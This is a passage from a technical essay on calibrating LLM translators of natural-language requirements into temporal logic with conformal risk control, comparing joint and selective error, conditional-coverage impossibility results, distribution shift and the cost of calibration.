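For STL, all five runs agreed on 161 wrong translations in a combined calibration set of 600. This gives the agreement score a floor of 162/601, or 27%, so a system that used only this score would withhold every formula at a 10% limit. Back-translation scores vary more and have a floor of 5.8%. The combined score has a floor of 4.8%, which corresponds to 28 wrong translations tied at the lowest score.

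Breaking ties at random would avoid the floor, but it wouldn't make the accepted formulas more likely to be correct. A small enough random selection from the unanimous translations would satisfy a 10% limit on joint risk, but 37.5% of the selected formulas would still be wrong.

### Results on temporal logic

Wang and colleagues tested the method on their GPT-5.2 translator, which had an error rate of about 48%. They calibrated it separately for each of the three tiers of sentences, randomly choosing 200 sentences from the tier for calibration and 150 others for testing. They kept all paraphrases of a formula in the same set, and repeated the procedure 100 times.

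They compared the method with a threshold from split conformal prediction, applied to the same scores. The table shows the average joint risk on STL for four of the six limits they tried.

| Limit | Risk control: up to 2 propositions | Risk control: 3 | Risk control: 4 or more | Split conformal: up to 2 | Split conformal: 3 | Split conformal: 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | withheld everything | 4.6% | 1.2% | 34.9% | 37.1% | 48.5% |
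| 10% | 6.9% | 9.7% | 9.4% | 32.6% | 32.9% | 37.3% |
| 20% | 19.0% | 19.2% | 18.4% | 27.5% | 29.6% | 23.3% |
| 30% | 29.3% | 30.1% | 29.1% | 23.7% | 27.8% | 18.3% |

Risk control kept errors within the limit, allowing for sampling error, in all 18 combinations of tier and limit, though in one it did so by withholding every formula. The 1.2% for the largest formulas is probably so low because many of the 100 splits had no usable threshold at a 5% limit.

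The split conformal threshold exceeded the limit in 13 of the 18 combinations. Its joint risk also rose as the limit tightened, from 18.3% at a limit of 30% to 48.5% at a limit of 5% for the largest formulas. This happens because a 5% limit becomes a 95% coverage target, and higher coverage requires a looser threshold. The comparison is therefore a reason not to use a prediction-set threshold to accept single formulas, but it is not evidence against prediction sets used as intended.

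Wang and colleagues calculated the acceptance rates separately, after pooling the three tiers into one calibration set of 600. At a 10% error limit, the system accepted 34.7% of STL translations with the combined score and 28.0% with back-translation alone.

On LTL, pooled calibration withheld every formula at a 10% limit, regardless of the score. Separate calibration accepted some formulas in two of the three tiers, with joint risks of 7.7% and 9.8%. It withheld every formula with at most two propositions, where 36 wrong translations out of 200 tied at the lowest score and the floor was 18.4%. An engineer with a three-proposition requirement like the guard door's could therefore get a formula with separate calibration but not with pooled calibration, using the same translator, score and limit.

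### How many accepted formulas are wrong

If the system reaches the 10% joint-risk limit on STL while accepting 34.7% of formulas, about 29% of the accepted formulas are wrong (10/34.7). This selective error is lower than the translator's 48%, but still substantial. The same joint-risk limit can correspond to very different selective errors.

| Case | Acceptance rate | Selective error if joint risk is 10% |
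|---|---|---|
| Translator with a 10% error rate, everything accepted | 100% | 10% |
| SpaTiaL, combined score | 88.9% | 11% |
| STL, combined score | 34.7% | 29% |
| STL, back-translation only | 28.0% | 36% |
| GPT-5.2, formulas accepted at random | 21% | 48% |

The result in the last row doesn't require a useful score, because accepting about one formula in five at random keeps joint risk at 10%, although the accepted formulas are as unreliable as the rest. A perfect score would rank every correct translation above every wrong one and could allow 62% of GPT-5.2's formulas to be accepted at the same limit, with a selective error of 16%. The combined score performs closer to random acceptance than to a perfect score.

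A stricter limit can't solve the problem on STL. The group with the lowest combined score contains 28 errors, so accepting any translations makes joint risk at least 4.7% (28 of 600). Selective error is therefore at least 13% at acceptance rates up to 34.7%. With looser thresholds, at least 10% of all translations are accepted errors, and even a perfect ranking couldn't add enough correct translations to bring selective error below 16%.

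With a better score, selection can make the error rate among accepted formulas much lower, as it did for SpaTiaL, the logic with spatial relations. On SpaTiaL's hardest tier, the fine-tuned Llama translator got 30.9% of sentences wrong. At a 10% limit, the system withheld about 23% of the formulas and had a joint risk of 8.8%, so about 11% of the accepted formulas were wrong.

### Which rate an engineer needs

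Joint risk is useful for planning. If a project has 200 requirements similar to the STL sentences, a 10% limit means its managers can expect at most 20 wrong formulas to reach the verifier. Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, recommend a limit on joint risk when total harm must stay below a fixed amount, and a limit on the error per accepted case when every accepted case has to be low-risk.

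The system would accept about 69 of the 200 formulas. An engineer looking at one of them already knows that the system accepted it, so the relevant figure is the selective error of up to 29%. For a guard door, this rate matters more than the 10% limit because the verifier will use the accepted formula as the requirement. Telling the engineer that the system has "a 10% error limit" would be accurate but very misleading.

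The other 131 requirements add nothing to the joint risk, but somebody still has to translate them. At the 28% error rate of the researchers in Greenman and colleagues' study, about 37 more formulas would be wrong. A careful team should do better, but a low joint risk is little evidence that the finished set of formulas is correct if most of them didn't come from the model.

Even methods described as selective may limit only joint risk for a single requirement. Bai and Jin define selective risk as the average share of accepted cases that are wrong in a batch of new cases, counting the share as zero when no cases are accepted. This is close to selective error for large batches, but it equals joint risk for a batch of one. If an engineer submits one guard-door requirement at a time, an accepted formula could therefore have a 29% chance of being wrong even with a 10% limit on selective risk.

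### Limiting selective error directly

C. K. Chow studied the trade-off between errors and rejections for character recognition in 1957. The study of systems that can decline to answer is now called selective classification. Many of its methods estimate the trade-off without guaranteeing the error rate among accepted answers.

Selective error can't simply replace joint risk in conformal risk control, because a more cautious threshold can raise selective error. If the 20 least suspect formulas include one error, and it is among the five least suspect, accepting all 20 gives a selective error of 5%, while accepting only those five gives 20%. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when the loss can rise in this way, the risk under conformal risk control can exceed its limit by almost any amount.

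One remedy uses the fact that selective error is at most α exactly when the average of $A(Z-\alpha)$ is at most zero, provided the system accepts something. With a limit of 10%, each accepted wrong formula adds 0.9 to the sum and each accepted correct one subtracts 0.1, so nine correct formulas offset one wrong one. *LEC* (2025) uses such a constraint for language-model answers, and *SCOPE* (2026) applies the same idea to language models that act as judges. The sum can still rise and fall as the threshold changes. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore adds a safety margin, which lowers the number of accepted answers. Its basic guarantee again holds on average over calibration sets.

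*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) gives a guarantee for the user's actual calibration set. For each possible threshold, the method tests the hypothesis that selective error is above the limit, using exact binomial probabilities on the accepted calibration cases. It can start with the strictest threshold and loosen it until a test fails. With 90% confidence, all the thresholds that passed have a selective error within the limit.

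For a limit of 10% at 90% confidence, a threshold passes the test with 22 accepted cases and no errors, or 38 with one error. With 100 accepted cases, it can have up to five errors. If the true selective error were 5%, a threshold with 100 accepted cases would pass about 62% of the time. Collecting 100 accepted cases at an acceptance rate of 34.7% takes about 290 calibration requirements, which is feasible. But the test would almost always reject the STL thresholds above because their selective error is above 10%, and a different guarantee would not fix a score that ranks errors poorly.

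The researchers tested the method on image classification with 5,000 calibration images, an error limit of 15% and 90% confidence. They dropped thresholds that accepted fewer than 25 images, since so few cases give a poor estimate of the error rate.

Xu, Guo and Wei (2025), in *Selective Conformal Risk Control*, first decide which cases to accept and then build prediction sets for them. Enlarging the sets can only reduce the error, so ordinary conformal risk control works in the second step. However, prediction sets bring back the problem of giving a verifier several formulas. A system that must return one formula can't enlarge its answer to meet the limit.

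The method has an exact version, which recalculates the threshold for every new case, and a reusable version with a high-probability guarantee. For a 10% limit, the exact version needs at least nine accepted calibration cases. The reusable version needs far more because it relies on general bounds that leave wide margins. By its formulas, a 10% limit at 90% confidence and an acceptance rate of 34.7% would require about 1,850 calibration cases with no errors among those accepted, even if the user considered only one pair of thresholds. Xu and colleagues had about 10,000 calibration images for one experiment and 5,800 for the other, so the margins had little effect on them. The reusable version would be of no use to a project with 200 checked formulas.

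Low acceptance rates make selective error harder to bound because fewer calibration cases contribute to the estimate. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Yu and Liu, 2026) reduces this problem with bounds that account for the observed variation. If the minimum acceptance rate falls from 40% to 10%, the safety margin of an older method grows fourfold, while theirs grows twofold. Their method also guarantees that minimum acceptance rate, so it cannot meet the error limit by withholding nearly everything. It accepted more cases than an older one on two image tasks but did worse on a third.

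Bai and Jin's batch method needs less data because it guarantees the error limit only on average. They used 100 calibration cases to select reliable machine-written X-ray reports. In simulations with 1,000 calibration cases, methods based on general high-probability bounds also stayed within the error limits but accepted far fewer cases than Bai and Jin's method.

The developers of these selective-error methods tested them on images, medical and drug data, and language-model answers, but not on temporal logic. The closest task on which researchers have tried to limit the error of accepted outputs is probably text-to-SQL, the translation of English questions into database queries. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) reports that the labels used to mark queries right or wrong determine the risk figure such a method produces. The same applies to temporal logic, where the 10% limit restricts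 how often accepted formulas disagree with the reference formulas, including reference formulas that are faulty.

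## What an average guarantee says about one new requirement

Suppose a conformal translator meets its guarantee exactly, so that 95% of its prediction sets contain the right formula. The guarantee is marginal, meaning it holds on average over all the requirements that might arrive. The engineer with the guard door has only one requirement, and the guarantee does not establish premise 4, that the average rate applies to the single case.

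The table shows how 1,000 requirements could meet the 95% target exactly while the sets for one rare kind fail half the time.

| Kind of requirement | Number | Sets without the right formula | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rare kind | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| All others | 960 | 30 | 3.1% |
| Total | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |

In *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, Vovk (2012) gives the example of a predictor that is wrong for 10% of men and for no women. If there are as many women as men, its overall error rate is 5%, but Vovk points out that both groups could object to calling 5% the probability of error.

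A 95% average limits how common such failures can be. A kind of requirement that fails half the time can make up at most 10% of the total, because at that share it accounts for all of the 5% of failures the average allows. Colombo (2026), in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*, proves the general version. If the average coverage is at least 1 − α, then for any δ between 0 and 1, at least a share 1 − δ of inputs have coverage of at least 1 − α/δ. With α = 5% and δ = 10%, at least 90% of inputs have coverage of 50% or more, but the guarantee doesn't identify which inputs those are.

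Colombo also gives a bound that improves when coverage varies little from input to input. On four standard data sets, including small photographs and forest maps, the estimated variances ranged from 0.007 to 0.015, which would raise the 50% to between 58% and 70%. Coverage could vary much more in translation. If a system always builds the same set for a given sentence, and everyone who writes that sentence means the same thing, the coverage for that sentence is either 0% or 100%. The 95% is then an average over sentences that always succeed and sentences that always fail, and the engineer needs to know which kind the new requirement is.

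### Which class does the sentence belong to?

An obvious remedy is to use the error rate for requirements like this one. But the guard-door sentence is a robotics sentence, an "until" sentence and a sentence with an unstated "always", all at once. Suppose a company has checked 1,000 translations with these (invented) results:

| Class | Checked | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requirements | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |
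| Robotics | 600 | 24 | 4% |
| Contains "until" | 100 | 12 | 12% |
| Leaves "always" unstated | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| All three features | 4 | 1 | 25% |

The guard-door sentence belongs to every class in the table, so any of the five rates could be taken as its chance of error. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. The most specific class seems most relevant, but it has only four sentences. With one error among them, Wilson's method gives a range of 5% to 70% for the true rate. Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher of probability, recommended using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. That rules out the last row, but it doesn't settle whether to use 12% or 20%. The rates for the larger classes don't determine the rate for the combination either, because they would barely change if all four sentences had been right or all four wrong.

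The same features don't always make a sentence hard to translate, so knowing more about translation may not help with a new requirement. Wang and colleagues found that the hardest sentences were the largest in STL but the smallest in LTL, and they conclude that one can't assume in advance which structural group will be difficult.

For a safety requirement, a cautious engineer could use the highest of the well-measured rates, here 20%. The rate for the guard door requirement might still be higher, but this rule prevents anyone from choosing the robotics class because its rate is low.

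### Why no method can promise 95% for every sentence

A conditional guarantee would give 95% coverage for each exact sentence, whatever the population of requirements looks like, so there would be no need to choose a class. Vovk proved that no useful method can provide this guarantee, as did Lei and Wasserman (2012) in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*.

Suppose two worlds differ only in what people mean by the guard-door sentence: everyone who writes it means W in the first world and U in the second. If the sentence isn't in the calibration set, the calibration data look the same in both worlds, so the method behaves the same way in both. For the promise to hold in the second world, the method has to include the U formula at least 95% of the time, so it includes that formula just as often in the first. The same argument works for G(open → stop), for "the arm never stops", and for any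 other formula. The promise can therefore hold only if the method puts nearly every formula in nearly every set.

The theorems apply to inputs that have zero probability of occurring twice, such as exact measurements. Sentences can repeat, so the theorems don't strictly cover them, but this makes little practical difference. If one requirement in a million is the guard-door sentence, a set of 200 calibration cases will include it only 0.02% of the time. The argument then shows that a method with the conditional guarantee must include any given formula at least 94.98% of the time.

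Vovk notes that the guarantee can hold for a specific input if that input occurs often, because the method can then calibrate on identical inputs alone. A company with hundreds of copies of one sentence could do this, but it could also just store the checked formula and reuse it.

Estimating the sentence's error probability directly, without building a set, has the same difficulty. That probability is an average of zeros and ones for one exact input, and *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) lists similar impossibility results for such averages.

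Lei and Wasserman show that, with enough data, their method's coverage approaches 95% for each input under the stronger assumption that similar inputs have similar answers. This assumption is reasonable for blood pressure as a function of age, but doubtful for LTL, where changing only "until" to "while" can give a sentence a quite different meaning.

In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019), Barber, Candès and colleagues asked whether a weaker guarantee is achievable. Their example is a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients overall but could be wrong for every patient under 25. They considered a guarantee of 95% coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least 10% of the population, however it is defined. A method that fails on at most 0.5% of the whole population meets this guarantee, because even if all the failures fell in a subgroup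 with a 10% share, its failure rate would be at most 5%. But they proved that, when inputs don't repeat, no method that meets the guarantee can do essentially better than one with 99.5% coverage overall.

With 200 calibration cases, a 99.5% target makes the threshold the highest of the 200 scores, so a single badly translated calibration sentence could make every set very large. A system that accepts or withholds single formulas would need an overall limit of 1% to keep joint risk within 10% in every such subgroup by the simple method. The strictest limit that Wang and colleagues could support on STL was 4.8%, so at 1% their system would withhold every formula.

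### Groups fixed in advance

A guarantee is still possible for each of a few groups if someone defines the groups before looking at the calibration results. In Vovk's version, every calibration case belongs to a category, and the system compares a new case only with those in its own category. For example, a company could calibrate "until" sentences separately from the rest. The usual rank argument then applies within each category, so the 95% holds on average over "until" sentences as well as overall. Lei and Wasserman call this local validity. The impossibility result doesn't rule it out because a group, unlike an exact sentence, provides repeated observations.

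The groups also have to be identifiable for a new requirement. Wang and colleagues calibrated separately by the number of propositions in the reference formula, but a new requirement has no reference formula. Their sentences contain placeholders, so in practice one can count those instead. For a raw sentence, somebody has to decide whether "the operator resets it" is one proposition or two.

If the categories don't overlap, the guard-door sentence can belong to only one group. Barber and colleagues describe a method that allows overlapping groups. It computes a threshold for each listed group that contains the new sentence and uses the largest. Suppose the guard-door sentence belongs to three groups, with thresholds of 0.6 for robotics, 0.7 for "until" and 0.85 for an unstated "always". In the earlier prediction-set example, the W formula, the U formula and the version without G scored 0.5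 or less, and G(open → stop) scored 0.8. The method uses the 0.85 threshold, so the engineer has to consider all four formulas, whereas the robotics threshold alone would have left out G(open → stop).

This method guarantees 95% on average for robotics sentences, for "until" sentences and for sentences with an unstated "always". It guarantees 95% for sentences with all three features only if that combination is also on the list. The company in the example has only four such sentences, and a 95% threshold needs at least 19, so if the combination were listed, the set for such a sentence would contain every formula. The impossibility result becomes relevant again as the list of groups grows. Barber and colleagues show that the method works well when the collection of groups is simple compared with the amount of calibration data, but that no method can help much when the collection is sufficiently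 rich.

Group guarantees therefore require more data. Three yes-or-no features divide requirements into eight groups, and 200 calibration cases for each would take 1,600 checked formulas. Ten features would take more than 200,000. Wang and colleagues point out that smaller groups also raise the lowest error limit that a group can support. The company can save some effort by searching for requirements of a rare kind, since the guarantee for a group only needs cases representative of that group.

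### When the population changes

Group guarantees still require new requirements to come from the same population as the calibration cases. If they don't, the probability that the prediction set contains the right formula can fall by at most the total variation distance between the two populations, which is the largest difference in any one event's probability between them. If the distance is 0.15, a 95% guarantee becomes an 80% guarantee. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) uses the same subtraction when predicting whether a running system will satisfy its formula.

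The success rate falls by the full 15 percentage points if 15% of the old requirements, all of which the model translated correctly, are replaced by a new kind that it always mistranslates.

The bound can be useless when applied to whole sentences. If the calibration set has only delivery instructions and the new project has only interlocks, the two populations share no sentences, so the distance is 1 and the bound allows coverage as low as zero, even if the translator handles interlocks perfectly. Coverage depends only on the scores of the right formulas, so the distance between the two populations of scores gives a bound that is at least as good and often much better. But computing those scores for the new project requires knowing its right formulas.

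A company may have calibration cases from several sources, some closer to the new project than others. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) handles this by giving each case a weight between 0 and 1, chosen in advance. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) states the resulting guarantee as

$$P(\text{covered}) \;\ge\; 1-\alpha-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \tilde w_i\, d_{TV}(Z, Z^i), \qquad \tilde w_i = \frac{w_i}{1+\sum_j w_j}.$$

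Here $Z$ is the list of calibration cases followed by the new case, $Z^i$ is the same list with case $i$ and the new case swapped, and $d_{TV}$ is the total variation distance. If the cases are exchangeable, swapping them doesn't change the list's distribution, so no coverage is lost.

Suppose a company has 100 cases from its own earlier projects, each with a distance of 0.05, and 200 benchmark sentences, each with a distance of 0.6. With equal weights, coverage could fall by 41.5 points. Giving the benchmark sentences a weight of 0.1 reduces the possible loss to 14 points, and leaving them out reduces it to 5. Keeping some weight on the benchmark sentences can still be useful because a threshold based on more cases varies less. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* suggests giving recent data more weight, which is sensible for a company whose requirements change slowly. The company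 can choose the weights, but a real company wouldn't know the distances, which are invented for this example.

### Reweighting and safety margins

If the new population differs only in how often each sentence occurs, weighting the calibration cases can restore the full 95%. Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues introduced this method in 2019. It weights each case by its likelihood ratio, which is the sentence's frequency in the new population divided by its frequency in the calibration population. If "until" sentences make up 10% of the calibration population and 40% of the new project, and nothing else differs, each "until" sentence gets a weight of 4 and every other sentence 0.67. *Kernel-based Optimally Weighted Conformal Time-Series Prediction* (2024) adapts the idea to data that change over time.

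The threshold is then the score at or below which the calibration cases hold 95% of the total weight. The total includes the new sentence's own weight, which is treated as lying above every score. With 200 calibration cases whose weights average 1, a new sentence with a ratio of 20 has 9% of the total. The calibration cases hold only the other 91%, so the threshold is infinite and the set contains every formula. In this case, the result makes it obvious that the calibration data provide too little information about the sentence.

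A classifier trained to tell old sentences from new ones can estimate the ratios from the English alone, without checked formulas. But if the calibration population contains no interlocks, the ratio for an interlock is infinite and no weighting can help. Weighting also assumes that a sentence means the same thing in both populations, so it can't correct for a change of convention. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) treats a change in the inputs separately from a change in how answers depend on inputs, but both still have to be estimated or bounded.

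Robust conformal prediction uses a safety margin instead. *Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) constructs prediction sets that keep their coverage for every population within a chosen distance of the calibration population. If distance is measured by total variation, keeping 95% coverage at distances up to 0.03 requires calibrating at 98%. For distances up to 0.15, it would require calibrating at 110%, which is impossible, so only a set containing every formula would guarantee 95% coverage.

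The method requires an estimate of how far the population might shift. Cauchois and colleagues call estimating the expected shift an essential component of their approach, and *When Environments Shift* (2026), which applies robust conformal prediction to planning, uses a fixed bound on the shift in its formulas. A company could measure the shifts between its past projects and use the largest, if it assumes that the next project won't be more unusual. Measuring the shift for the new project requires checked formulas from that project, and those would be more useful as a new calibration set.

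### A guarantee on unfamiliar tasks

Sundarsingh and colleagues tested ConformalNL2LTL without any correction. They kept the calibration data from their delivery robot but used 200 new instructions from three other kinds of work (communication, conversation with people, and exploration), such as "Send sensor data as soon as you get confirmation from agent 4". The prompts listed the new actions and the rules for naming propositions. The new instructions had the same mix of short and long formulas as the old ones, with 36.5% needing at most two propositions and 19.5% more than four, so the number of propositions can't explain the results.

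| Target | Success on familiar tasks | Success on unfamiliar tasks | Unfamiliar formulas that needed a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94.44% | 79.5% | 3.5% |
| 97% | 96.77% | 80.5% | 4% |
| 99% | 99.24% | 84.5% | 6% |

Success fell by about 15 or 16 points at each target. By the total variation bound, the distance between the two populations must be about 0.15 or more, allowing for sampling error. Each success rate comes from about 200 translations, so its interval is roughly plus or minus 5 or 6 points. The performance is reasonable for such a severe shift, as Sundarsingh and colleagues say, but an engineer who relied on the 99% target would have seen about fifteen times as many errors as expected.

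Most of the system's failed translations came without a request for help. At the 95% target, 20.5% of translations failed, but the system consulted a person on only 3.5% of formulas. Even if every translation with a consultation failed, at least 17 of those 20.5 percentage points were failures without one. At the 99% target, 15.5% of translations failed, and at least 9.5 of those points were failures without a consultation.

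Some of these failures may have been visible, because when the two models propose no symbol in common, the system stops without asking anyone to choose. Sundarsingh and colleagues don't report how often that happened, but they say that in most errors the right symbol was missing from one or both models' sets. When GPT-4o proposes only one symbol, the system uses it without a further check, so most of the failures were probably wrong formulas returned without a warning.

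Raising the target from 95% to 99% is supposed to cut errors to a fifth, but on the unfamiliar tasks it cut them only from 20.5% to 15.5%. A stricter threshold catches low-confidence symbols but does little about wrong ones that the models chose with high confidence.

### Rejecting unfamiliar sentences

Wang and colleagues try to detect shift before translation. Their filter turns each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that similar sentences get similar lists. It measures the average distance from the new sentence to its nearest neighbours in a reference collection, and compares this with the same measurement for other known sentences. With 50 such sentences and a 5% level, the filter rejects the new sentence if at most one of the 50 is at least as far from the collection.

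By the usual rank argument, the filter wrongly rejects a sentence from the same source as the 50 comparison sentences with probability at most 2 in 51, or 3.9%. In the tests on STL, the filter rejected 0.6%, 5.4% and 0.7% of familiar sentences in the three tiers. Wang and colleagues attribute the variation to chance, because there were only 50 comparison sentences.

This guarantee limits false alarms but not the number of unfamiliar sentences that get through. To measure that, Wang and colleagues set the acceptance threshold on one tier of STL sentences, with a 10% limit on joint risk, and then supplied sentences from another tier. The results in the paper's text differ from those in its table for several of the six combinations. They match for a system calibrated on three-proposition sentences and given sentences with four or more, where the joint risk was 12.3% without the filter and 7.6%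 with it.

The filter did not change the joint risk in the opposite direction, when a system calibrated on larger sentences received three-proposition ones. Wang and colleagues say that the filter generally catches a shift from shallower to deeper sentences but lets the reverse shift through. The simplest sentences don't fit that description, because the filter rejected 39.5% of them when the reference sentences had three propositions and 32.1% when they had four or more. The higher rejection rate brought no extra safety, since the joint risk after filtering was the same in both cases. Wang and colleagues' other remark, that three-proposition sentences resemble both neighbouring groups, may be a better summary.

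For someone writing a requirement about a guard door, this is a mild test, because all the sentences come from one data set with placeholders for the propositions. The filter was not tested on a new vocabulary, a new author or a new kind of machine. It would probably flag "safe torque-off" among delivery instructions, but it might also reject an easy requirement because its words are unusual. It can't detect a change of convention, because the sentence and its embedding stay the same.

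### Calibrating on the project's own requirements

The best solution to most of these problems is to collect the calibration set from the project where the translator will be used. The company draws requirements at random from the project's full list, has experts write and check formulas for them, and uses the results to set the threshold. If the translator's requirements come from the rest of that list, they are exchangeable with the sample, and nobody has to estimate a ratio or a distance. The draw has to be random because engineers who start with the requirements easiest to formalize will leave the harder ones for the translator.

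The cost in checked formulas depends on what the company wants to claim.

| Claim about a prediction set | Checked formulas |
|---|---|
| 95% on average over possible calibration sets | 19 |
| 95% coverage from this calibration set, with 95% confidence | 59 |
| 95% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points | 200 |
| The same, for each of five separate groups | 1,000 |
| 99% coverage from this calibration set, with 95% confidence | 299 |

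If two experts each spend half an hour on a formula, 59 formulas take 59 hours of expert time and 1,000 take 1,000 hours, about half a working year for one person. The experts also have to agree with each requirement's author on what it means, or the guarantee will cover the wrong formulas.

Some changes during the project require much more work than others. If the provider updates the model or somebody edits the prompt, the old threshold is no longer valid, but the company can still use the checked formulas. It can run the new translator on the stored sentences and compute a new threshold without more work from the experts. It should not use those sentences as worked examples in the prompt or to choose among many prompts, since either would make the translator look better on them than on new requirements.

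New authors require more work, because the stored formulas record how the previous authors read ambiguous sentences. Requirements from a new engineer or a new product line therefore need new labels. A company could spread out the work by checking a random tenth of all new requirements as they arrive and giving recent ones more weight, but about 590 requirements would have to arrive from the new source before 59 of them had been checked.

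For a small project, calibration may not be worth the effort. In a project with 200 requirements, a calibration set of 200 would use all of them, and a set of 59 would use nearly a third. The method saves expert time when thousands of requirements are coming from a stable source. An engineer concerned only with the guard door could have an expert check that one formula. Getting any 95% set for it would take at least 19 checked formulas, and the 95% would still be an average over the project.
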